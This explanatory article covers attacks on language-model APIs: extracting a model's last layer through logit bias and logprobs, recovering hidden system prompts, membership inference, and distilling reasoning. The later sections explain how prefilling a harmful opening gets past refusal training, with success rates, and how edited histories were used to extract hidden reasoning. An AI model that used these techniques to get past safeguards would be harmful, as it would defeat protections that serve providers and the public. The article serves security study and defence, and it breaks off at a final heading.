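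Without logit bias, honest customers would lose a useful control. Developers use it to keep output in a required format and to shift a model's style without retraining it. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a fixed list of learned biases to adapt a model without access to its weights.

A blocklist is a compromise, in which the caller can forbid tokens but can't raise or lower them by degrees. It keeps some of the formatting uses and loses the subtler ones. Carlini and colleagues say that it would prevent their attack, but this is true only if the returned logprobs ignore the blocklist. Otherwise a caller could adapt their own method for a bias of −1. Blocking a token with probability p makes every other token more likely by a factor of 1 / (1 − p). If the top token's logprob is y before the block and y′ after it, then

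p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

Blocking *gone* in the toy model raises the logprob of *hot* from −0.4402 to −0.4076, and the formula correctly gives p = 0.032. The caller could repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. A blocklist is a good defence when the provider combines it with OpenAI's rule that logprobs ignore the caller's changes. At temperature 0, the caller can then learn the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their scores, which are needed to calculate the last layer.

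Forbidding logit bias and logprobs in the same request has much the same effect as OpenAI's change. It is slightly stricter, because OpenAI's customers can still use both and receive logprobs calculated before the bias is applied. Neither restriction prevents the binary search, which doesn't need logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues think OpenAI is relying on that search's inefficiency for protection.

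### Adding noise

A provider could add random noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues tested this on logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage. As expected, more noise made the stolen matrix less accurate but also made the outputs less useful. They call these experiments preliminary and don't recommend a particular amount of noise.

The noise has to be the same every time a caller sends the same prompt, as it was in their test. If it changes each time, a caller can send each query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the error to a tenth. Production APIs already have some noise that changes between calls. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average. In tests on open models, they could often detect very small changes to the weights by averaging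 ten answers from each version.

Adding noise only to the reported logprobs doesn't hinder the binary search, because the search depends on which token the model produces. To affect the search, the provider must add noise before the model chooses a token, which also affects the text that every customer receives.

### Limiting queries per prompt

An attacker needs more than h logits for the same prompt to find the hidden dimension h. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider capping logit-bias queries per prompt. A top-5 answer reveals at most five logits, so a cap of one-fifth of a chosen dimension would hide any hidden dimension up to that size. To hide dimensions up to 4,096, the cap would be about 819 queries per prompt.

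Unlike a general rate limit, this cap wouldn't affect most customers, because few send one prompt hundreds of times with different biases. But a provider can't derive the cap directly from the model's real dimension, because the cap would then reveal that dimension. The provider also has to keep a record of every prompt.

The more serious weakness is that an attacker can open many accounts and use a separate allowance on each. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries across all customers, which Carlini and colleagues warn could create significant privacy risks. For example, a caller who found that the allowance for an unusual prompt was already partly used would learn that someone else had sent it.

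### Disguising or changing the last layer

The provider can also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues add extra columns to the projection matrix, in directions that the real columns don't use, and feed them random numbers alongside the internal state. The extra columns are small enough to leave the output almost unchanged but large enough to look real in the singular values. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

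This requires no retraining and takes no features away from customers. However, it protects only the size of the model, because the real directions are still in the data the attacker collects, mixed with the false ones. Here too the random numbers must stay the same for a repeated prompt, or the attacker could average them out and leave only the real 768 directions.

A different architecture could remove the weakness that the attack exploits, which is that the internal state is much shorter than the list of logits. A provider could put a non-linear step before the last layer and make that layer's input longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the layer would need over 10 billion weights, more than the 7 billion that Finlayson and colleagues guess for the whole of gpt-3.5-turbo. They mention other designs that avoid the problem and perform well, but adopting one would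 mean training a new model.

### Looking for suspicious queries

The last option is to leave the API as it is and look for customers who seem to be extracting the model. The basic attack is easy to spot because it sends the same short prompt thousands of times, changing which tokens are biased until it has covered the vocabulary. Detection doesn't affect honest users unless it mistakes them for attackers.

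Carlini and colleagues doubt that existing detectors would be enough. Researchers have proposed several detectors for model extraction and adversarial examples, but others have published ways around many of them. An attacker can make the queries look less alike, mix them with ordinary traffic, or divide them among accounts so that no single account looks unusual.

The number of queries is harder to hide. Extracting a matrix with 410 million entries takes about 1.5 billion queries at 3.7 per logit, or more than 17 days of continuous use at 1,000 queries a second. Detection therefore seems more promising as an addition to OpenAI's restriction than as a replacement for it, because the restriction forces the attacker to send far more queries.

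### Extraction work since the restrictions

The 2024 attacks recover logits only up to a common offset. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that real computers can also reveal the offset to an attacker who uses only a logit bias and the produced token.

The method exploits rounding. A standard 32-bit number has a limited number of digits, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. The gap is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above it. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the caller adds 2 to the first and 4.0000014 to the second. The exact sums are 32 and 32.0000014, but the computer rounds the second down to 32. The tokens tie, and the first wins if the software's tie-breaking rule favours it. If the logits were 29.875 and 27.875 instead, the probabilities would be identical, but the sums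 would fall below 32, where the gap is smaller. The computer would then round the second sum up, and the second token would win.

Chen and Gong repeated such tests to recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries, and either logit gives the offset. The method assumes that the same prompt always gives the same logits, that the software adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic, and that the caller knows roughly how large the logits are. It worked on all 128 prompts they tried with the small model Qwen3-0.6B in three widely used programs for running open models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). They also recovered the last layer of a very small model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, using only the tokens it produced.

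The offset gives an attacker one number per prompt beyond the 100,000 that the binary search already provides, and the matrix G remains unknown. The finding matters more as a warning that a mathematical proof about what an API hides may not hold for the software that runs it. The software can easily prevent this leak by subtracting the highest logit from all of them before it adds the bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so an attacker can't use any bias to tell them apart. This didn't change which tokens the models produced in Chen and Gong's tests, so it seems to have no downside for users, but it doesn't hinder the binary search.

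In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues use a single API call to identify the number format in which a model computes its logits. OpenAI's restriction doesn't cover this method because it requires no logit bias. A low-precision format can store only widely spaced values, and a logprob is a logit minus a number that is the same for every token. The researchers look for one number that, when added back to all 20 logprobs, produces only values the format can store.

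GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reportedly used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The number format reveals much less about a model than its last layer does. But the method for detecting the format uses 20 logprobs, the number OpenAI's API began returning at about the time it stopped logit bias from affecting them.

### Which models return logprobs now

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support logprobs or custom values for temperature or top-p. Its changelog entry doesn't mention logit bias. The entries for the later GPT-6 models, up to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, don't mention any of these features.

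Chauvin and colleagues received logprobs from the older GPT-4.1 series in August 2025. They also tested OpenRouter, which offers over 500 models from many providers, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. These included every available xAI model and many open models, such as Llama and Qwen, whose last layers anyone can download. An endpoint that returns logprobs isn't necessarily vulnerable to the cheap attack, which also needs a logit bias that changes the returned logprobs.

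Google has also returned logprobs since its restriction. Zhang and colleagues used them to determine that Gemini 2.0 computes its logits in 32 bits. Their method doesn't require logit biases, so it doesn't show whether Gemini accepts them.

The missing logprobs in GPT-6 Astra are not necessarily a security measure. OpenAI lists the missing features among things to consider when migrating from an older model and gives no security reason. By contrast, in March 2024 OpenAI changed an existing feature after researchers warned it about a particular attack, and the change removed exactly what that attack needed. It is less clear why OpenAI restricted echo in 2023. Carlini and colleagues cite that restriction as an example of the same type of defence, but they don't report OpenAI's reason for it.

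Astra would be a difficult target even if it accepted a logit bias. Callers can't set the temperature to 0, so they may have to count the results of many random samples to learn what one answer at temperature 0 would show. The model also always reasons before it answers. If that reasoning varies between queries, the answer follows different text each time, and the caller can't measure the same logits twice. These restrictions don't protect an older model that OpenAI still sells with logit bias and a temperature setting.

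## What else can detailed outputs give away?

Logprobs can expose more than a model's last layer. A caller can use them to reconstruct a secret prompt, to test whether a text was in the training data, or to train a competing model. Plain text serves the same purposes, sometimes nearly as well. (Logprobs can also guide automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because they show when a failed attempt came close.)

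### The hidden prompt

A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before the customer's messages. Customers don't see the system prompt, but it influences every reply, so an attacker can try to recover it from the replies. An attacker who has seen the reply to another user's prompt can try to recover that prompt with the same methods.

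Suppose the toy model's hidden prompt is one of three: "The tea is", "The soup is" or "The coffee is". The attacker can run the same model on their own prompts and thinks all three are equally likely. The probability of *hot* is 0.644 after tea, 0.399 after soup and 0.117 after coffee. If the API returns only the word *hot*, the attacker's confidence in tea rises from 33% to 56%. If it returns all four logprobs, the attacker can be certain, because soup and coffee would have given different numbers.

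A real attacker can't try every possible prompt, so *Language Model Inversion* trains a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the next-token distribution that follows it. The training data paired each of about 2.3 million prompts with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 possible next tokens.

The model's internal state has ample room for a prompt. Specifying 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 64 × log₂ 32,000, or about 960 bits, while a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold over 65,000 bits. But the model uses this state only to choose the next token, so it might have discarded most of the earlier text. To check, the researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the model's output distributions later in the text. Even far from the replaced word, the distributions differed when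 compared bit by bit. Much of the difference was in very unlikely tokens, which have almost no effect on what the model writes.

Top-k logprobs leave those tokens out. The inverter did poorly until it had almost the whole distribution, so the 20 logprobs an API might return are not much use to it on their own.

Later attacks use more of the reply. The table compares them on Llama 2 Chat, with prompts similar to those in the training data. Word overlap measures how many words the guess and the true prompt share, where 100 is a perfect score.

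| What the attacker sees | Whole prompt exactly right | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled reply | 0% | 65.1 |
| 64 sampled replies | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Full distribution at one position | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Full distributions at 64 positions | 51.1% | 88.9 |

An inverter given only one reply still got many of the prompt's words right, even though its exact-match rate was very low. That may be enough to reveal some secrets, such as a person's name in the prompt.

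The last row comes from *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Its method, PILS, measures only about h logits at each position, because those determine all the others. This makes it practical for an attacker to measure many positions. Later positions help because a model may not reveal part of its prompt until well into the reply. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the reply reached "fear". PILS recovered 60% of a set of programming prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text.

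### Recovering a prompt from text alone

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) introduced that text-only method in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. They sample 64 replies to the same hidden prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ, and give all of them to an inverter. The inverter needed only 30,000 training prompts. On the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, it recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the inverter that used one full distribution. An attacker can therefore learn more from a large enough sample of text than from a complete set of probabilities at a single position.

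PILS did better than both, but its tests used open models, which let the researchers read every logprob directly. Through an API that returns only text and accepts a logit bias, the best search takes 3.7 queries per logit. To recover one prompt, PILS would have to measure about 4,100 logits at each of 64 positions, which would take nearly a million queries, while Zhang and colleagues' method takes 64.

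Attackers also rarely get detailed outputs from a system with a secret prompt to steal. A developer who calls the API directly normally writes the whole prompt and has nothing to recover. Secret prompts are in finished products, where customers usually see only text. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of access and send only questions that an ordinary customer might ask.

System prompts are much harder to recover than the short instructions in the table. PILS's word overlap fell from 88.9 to 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of system prompts, probably because developers train chat models not to repeat their instructions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 system prompts with the method that uses several text replies and found no exact matches. But a competitor doesn't need the exact wording to clone a chatbot, and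 in the same test, a GPT-based comparison with the true prompts scored the guesses 79 out of 100.

These recovery rates depend heavily on how the attacker trains the inverter. Ye and colleagues trained each method on only 15,000 prompts per dataset and gave it a single reply or a single distribution to work from. The text method recovered about 4% of user prompts exactly, and the probability method recovered 0.05%. GPT-4o, with four examples and no special training, recovered 4.3%. Probabilities may contain more information than text, but an inverter seems to need far more examples to learn from them. Inverters based on probabilities also transfer badly between models. PILS, trained on Llama 2 and tested on Mistral 7B, had a word overlap of 37.7, against 61.0 for the text method.

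Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, need only one reply. They have the target model generate text from every token in its vocabulary, reverse the token order, and train a new model on the result. This model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can start from a reply and write backwards into the prompt. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of token overlap. They aim to find a prompt that would produce a similar reply, which may not be the prompt the user wrote.

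These results weaken the advice in *Language Model Inversion* that returning only text at temperature 0 is the one foolproof protection. An attacker who can set a logit bias can still find the probabilities by binary search, and one who can't still has the text of the reply to work from. A company can make its prompt harder to recover by choosing an API with few outputs and controls, but it would be safer to keep secrets out of the prompt.

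### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference on a language model usually relies on the model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. The simplest test averages the logprobs of all the tokens in the text. This average is usually reported as perplexity, which is exp(−average logprob). A low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data, but the text could also just be easy to predict, like a nursery rhyme or a standard software licence.

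Min-K% is a test that looks only at the most surprising tokens. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model thought very improbable, while a memorised text should contain fewer of them. The tester takes the k% of tokens with the lowest logprobs and averages those. Here are two invented ten-token texts, with k set to 20:

| | Eight easy tokens | Two hardest tokens | Average of all ten | Average of lowest 20% |
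|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | −0.5 each | −2.0, −3.0 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Text B | −0.1 each | −3.2, −5.0 | −0.9 | −4.1 |

The two texts have the same perplexity, about 2.46, but Min-K% treats A as more likely to be training data.

Both tests need the logprobs of tokens that the caller supplies. OpenAI's old combination of echo and logprobs returned these in a single query. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is a poor replacement, particularly for Min-K%, which uses the lowest-probability tokens in the text, the ones most likely to be missing from the list.

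*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PETAL, a method that estimates the missing token probabilities from the model's text output. PETAL gives the model the first word of a passage and asks for one token, then does the same with the first two words, and so on. Each time, it compares the model's choice with the real next token. If the passage says "The tea is warm" and the model chooses *hot*, then *warm* was probably fairly likely too. If the model chooses *gone*, *warm* was probably less likely.

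PETAL measures this similarity in meaning with a small language model. It then converts the similarity to an estimated logprob using a straight line fitted on an open model, for which the attacker can see both numbers. The slope was between 3.5 and 3.8 for four quite different models, so a line fitted on one model is a reasonable guide to another. The attacker then computes perplexity from the estimates. A 32-word passage takes a few dozen queries instead of one.

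He et al. compared PETAL with tests that use real logprobs on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Each score below is the probability that a test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text the model wasn't trained on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. WikiMIA and MIMIR are public collections of test passages.

| Test | What it needs | WikiMIA | MIMIR average |
|---|---|---|---|
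| Perplexity | Logprob of every token | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | Logprob of every token | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity compared with another model's | Logprob of every token | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| PETAL | Text | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to changed words (best version) | Text | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The robustness test that exposed members of a classifier's training set hardly works on language models. He et al. suggest this is because a language model is trained on each text only once or a few times, so its robustness differs little between texts it was trained on and texts it wasn't.

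None of these tests is reliable enough to support accusations about individual texts. On WikiMIA, Min-K% identified 8.8% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were training texts, as in the earlier example, a test with those rates would flag 88 texts correctly and 990 wrongly.

### What the membership tests really measure

WikiMIA sorts Wikipedia passages by date, counting those about events before a model's release as training data and those about later events as new. The two groups therefore differ in subject as well as membership. A test could score well because the later passages mention people and events too recent to appear in the model's training data, even if the target model had not memorized any of the older passages. He and colleagues report this criticism, made by Duan and co-authors, but still think that telling older texts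 from newer ones has practical uses, though for many purposes reading the date would do the same.

One result in the table supports the criticism. The third test subtracts the perplexity of another model, GPT-2 XL, to correct for texts that are easy or hard to predict. On WikiMIA this correction reduces the score from 0.64 to 0.50, as one would expect if most of the signal came from the texts themselves. This isn't proof, because GPT-2 XL may be a bad comparison.

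Duan and co-authors built MIMIR to remove the difference in dates. It draws both groups from the Pile, a public text collection on which the Pythia models trained, using the training portion for one group and the test portion for the other. The scores vary a lot by type of text:

| Type of text | Best test with logprobs | PETAL |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 0.58 |
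| Medical papers | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The high scores for mathematics and code may not show memorisation either. On the mathematics exercises, perplexity scored 0.91 for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, and 0.86 for the one with 6.9 billion. Larger models generally memorise more, so a test of memorisation should have worked better on the larger model. The two groups probably still differ in some other way.

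With the dates matched, logprobs raise the average score by about 0.03 over text, and by 0.11 for arXiv papers. These gains are a rough upper limit on how much logprobs help detect membership, because any remaining confound could account for part of both scores. For ordinary web pages, neither logprobs nor text does much better than chance. The clearest advantage of logprobs is that attackers need fewer queries.

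### What a student model learns from each token

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and its copy is the student. In the standard method, training on the teacher's full distribution changes the student's logit for each token in proportion to p − q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If only a sampled token is available, training replaces p with 1 for that token and 0 for every other token.

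Suppose the student starts by giving each of the toy model's four tokens a probability of 0.25. After "The tea is", training pushes its logits in these directions:

| Training signal | *hot* | *cold* | *weak* | *gone* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | +0.394 | −0.013 | −0.163 | −0.218 |
| Sampled *hot* | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sampled *gone* | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

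Over many samples, the pushes average out to the first row, because *hot* comes up in 64% of draws and *gone* in only 3%. A single sample can be badly misleading, however. The average squared error of the signal from one sampled token is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

which is 0.52 for the tea example. If the teacher had given one token a probability of 0.999, the error would be only about 0.002, and the sampled token would teach the student nearly as much as the full distribution. Logprobs therefore help most where several continuations are plausible, and much less in the middle of a familiar phrase or a line of code that can only continue one way.

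The difference is largest for rare tokens. An attacker would need about 3,000 samples after "The tea is" to estimate the probability of *gone* to within a tenth of its value, whereas a logprob gives it immediately. In practice, a student model needs fewer samples because it also learns from similar sentences in its training text.

An attacker can rarely get the full distribution for enough text to distill a model. Distillation uses millions of positions, and the binary search takes thousands of queries for each. Top-k logprobs come with the reply at no extra queries, so the realistic choice is between text alone and text with a short list of logprobs. For the image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied, training on the top five scores produced as good a student model as training on all 1,000. The same may be true of language models, since a few tokens often have most of the probability,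 but a result from an image classifier is only weak evidence for that.

Any student can learn from a teacher's text, but to learn directly from logprobs, the student needs tokens that match the teacher's, and vocabularies differ. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and shares only 13,324 of them with GPT-4o. A student with Llama 2's vocabulary would have to ignore many of GPT-4o's logprobs or find a way to translate them.

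Opinions differ on how much ability a student model gains from text. *Language Model Inversion* cites 2023 work by Gudibande and co-authors suggesting that imitation may copy a model's surface style without its knowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that distilled systems can gain abilities they would not otherwise have. The more recent concern is mainly about the model's reasoning, a kind of text that most chatbots didn't produce in 2023.

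### Reasoning text as an output

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The provider can return this text in full, summarise it or leave it out. If a model works through a mathematics problem in 2,000 tokens and then answers "7", a student model that sees only the answer has one token to learn from. A student that also sees the reasoning has 2,000 more, which show how to reach the answer. A summary may give the general approach but leaves out most of the steps. Logprobs only add detail to tokens the caller can already see.

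Anthropic's API returns Claude's raw reasoning only as an encrypted record, called a thinking block, which the caller sends back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, leaves out readable reasoning by default and provides a summary only on request. The caller may still learn how long the reasoning was. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a response field that gives the number of reasoning tokens billed.

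Anthropic can also refuse attempts to extract the reasoning, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for them even when Claude has produced no output, so an honest customer whose request is refused by mistake still pays. Anthropic said it measures few false positives in this category.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that callers could edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal the reasoning in an encrypted block. Anthropic calls such edits a common technique in "industrial-scale illicit distillation", which often involves thousands of fake accounts. It also warns that distilled models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

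Under preserved thinking, each block works only with the conversation that produced it. The API checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages have not changed since Claude wrote the block. If any of them has changed, the API by default rejects the request with an error. A developer can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without seeing that reasoning.

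Anthropic's developer guide, *preserved thinking*, lists which changes to a conversation invalidate its thinking blocks. Rewording an old message or adding an ordinary tool invalidates the blocks that come after the change. Removing a block from the middle invalidates all the later ones, because each block records the one before it. Developers can still add a message at the end, change a setting such as the maximum reply length, remove blocks from the beginning, or remove them all.

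Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there:

| Claude model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Check applies | Check doesn't apply |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |

According to the September developer guide, models after Fable 5.1 would enforce the check for everyone. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 came out later but exempt older accounts. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, apply the check to every account. An attacker who already had an older account could still edit their conversations with the other models, although Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for distillation.

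Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses and that some developers will have to change their software. The most likely cause of trouble is compaction, in which a program shortens a long conversation by summarising older messages. If the program keeps recent messages with their thinking blocks, those blocks no longer match the shortened history. Programs also fail the check if they update the system prompt with the current time, change the available tools during a session, or insert a reminder and delete it on the next turn.

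Developers can avoid the error by dropping the blocks, but Anthropic says this can significantly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. It offers replacements for most of these edits, several still in beta, including compaction on its own servers and a way to add instructions partway through a conversation. A program that replaces the entire history with one summary needs no changes, because it sends back no old thinking blocks. Customers who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything. Keeping the history unchanged can also reduce costs, since the API can reuse its earlier work on that text.

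Anthropic claims only that the check makes distillation harder, and it gives no figures for how much reasoning callers had extracted or how much extraction the check has stopped. An attacker can still collect Claude's answers and summaries of its reasoning through ordinary requests and use them for distillation.

Four of the models (Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) also tie each thinking block to the account that created it and any accounts linked to it. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without an error. This makes it harder for distillers to use a new account to continue conversations they saved before Anthropic banned the old one. It also protects honest users who share a transcript, because the encrypted reasoning may contain private information that they can't see and so can't remove.

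## What does writing the start of the model's reply let a caller do?

Prefill lets a caller write the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. It gives the caller no extra information. Developers use it to keep replies in a fixed format, but it can also get a model past the point where it would normally refuse. Anthropic began withdrawing prefill with a new Claude model in February 2026.

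### Continuing words the model didn't choose

The model receives a whole chat as one sequence of tokens. The provider's software adds markers at the start and end of each message, and the start marker shows whether the message comes from the system prompt, the user or the assistant (the model itself). To get a reply, the software adds the marker that starts an assistant message. The model then generates one token at a time until it produces the end marker.

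With prefill, the software puts the caller's text right after the marker that starts the assistant's turn and leaves the turn open. Nothing in the token sequence shows that the caller wrote this text, so the model computes the next token as if it had written the text itself.

Programmers often want an answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* gives the example of a program that asks Claude to extract a name and prefills the reply with `{"name": "`. The natural continuation is the name, a quotation mark and a closing brace. Without the prefill, Claude might start with "Here is the name you asked for", which the program couldn't read.

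The programmer could instead ask for an opening brace in the user's message. Claude would usually comply, but it would still choose the first token, so it could begin with a greeting, a question or a refusal. The difference is easiest to see if we split the probability of a reply into two parts:

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Asking a model to begin its reply with certain words can make that opening more likely, while prefilling the words guarantees it. Suppose a model would normally use the opening in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and continues in a particular way 90% of the time after it. In 10,000 queries, a caller would see the opening followed by that continuation about 9 times without prefill and about 9,000 times with it.

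Prefill sets only the opening of the reply. After the brace, Claude could still write that the text contains no name, or that it won't answer.

### Prefill compared with logit bias

A logit bias can also determine the first token. But it applies at every position, so a bias large enough to start the toy model's reply with *gone* makes it continue "gone gone gone". A caller who wants the reply to start with "Careful, the tea is" needs several different tokens in a particular order, and logit biases can't specify an order. They could force *Careful* in a one-token reply, but without prefill they couldn't make the model continue that same reply. Prefill lets them set the whole opening in one query.

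Prefill lets a caller choose where in a text to measure the model's token probabilities. When an API returns the top 20 logprobs, the caller can prefill the first ten words of a passage and read the probability of the passage's next token if it is among the 20. Repeating this along the passage recovers part of what OpenAI's old combination of echo and logprobs gave in one query. Prefill also lets a caller return to exactly the same point in a reply, even if the model's sampled replies normally differ after a few words. It can't replace logit bias in the attack on the last layer, because it changes all the logits unpredictably instead of shifting one by a known amount.

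### Why the first few tokens matter for refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training chat models to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of their replies. They tested models from Meta and Google on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat started its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

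The researchers then prefilled refusals in the base versions of these models, which had no safety training. The table shows the share of harmful replies:

| Prefilled opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Nobody had trained the base models to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what was asked. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

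To find out whether the chat models' training had done this, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 2.22. If the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.02. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

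Some of that drop is to be expected in any model, because once a text is well under way, its earlier words largely determine the next one. The prefill test is more direct. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to the 330 instructions. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, 42.1% of its replies were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% were. Most of the effect therefore came from the first five tokens, but the safety training still had some influence later, since over 40% of replies were harmless even after a 40-token prefill.

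Fine-tuning experiments also support this conclusion. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and restrained later tokens only weakly. The share rose only to 4.6%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example answers put the refusal at the start, and are unlikely to think of writing one that begins harmfully and then breaks off. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies. Once it consistently opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is nothing later in the reply for training to penalise. In the extreme case, training reduces the probability of the first harmful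 token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole harmful reply is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model looks perfectly safe, but a caller who supplies the first token gets the rest.

### Can a model recover after a bad opening?

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They set k to 0 half of the time, so that the refusal came first as usual, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, together with ordinary requests that they paired with the model's own earlier answers. On average, the training minimised

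0.2 × [−ln P(refusal, given the request and k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−ln P(earlier answer, given the ordinary request)]

The first term teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, and the second discourages it from changing how it answers everyone else. The share of harmful replies fell sharply:

| Tokens prefilled | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
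| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Retraining only slightly reduced how often judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison. But the longest prefill in the table is well within the 100 tokens used in training, so the table doesn't show how the retrained model would handle a much longer one.

The training also helped against attacks that don't need prefill, such as automated searches for prompt text that makes an agreeable opening likely. On the same 330 instructions, it cut the success rate of one search method from 36.5% to 18.4%. That is a much smaller improvement than for prefill, so the opening can't be the only reason these attacks work.

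Later research has also extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests training models in stages on pairs of better and worse replies. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The paper also reports that the staged models resisted prefill better, and attributes this to the stronger suppression of later tokens.

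*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state may indicate that a reply is harmful even while the model continues it. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply. A simple linear test on the model's internal state at that marker could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so more easily as replies grew longer. The internal state at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. A provider could presumably use this test to stop a harmful reply that a caller had started.

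These studies show that developers can train or monitor for recovery, but they don't show how often commercial models recover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that prefill was "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but doesn't name those models or give success rates. Anthropic reports only how Opus 4.6 responds to a weaker technique, in which the caller invents complete earlier replies.

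### Claude models without prefill

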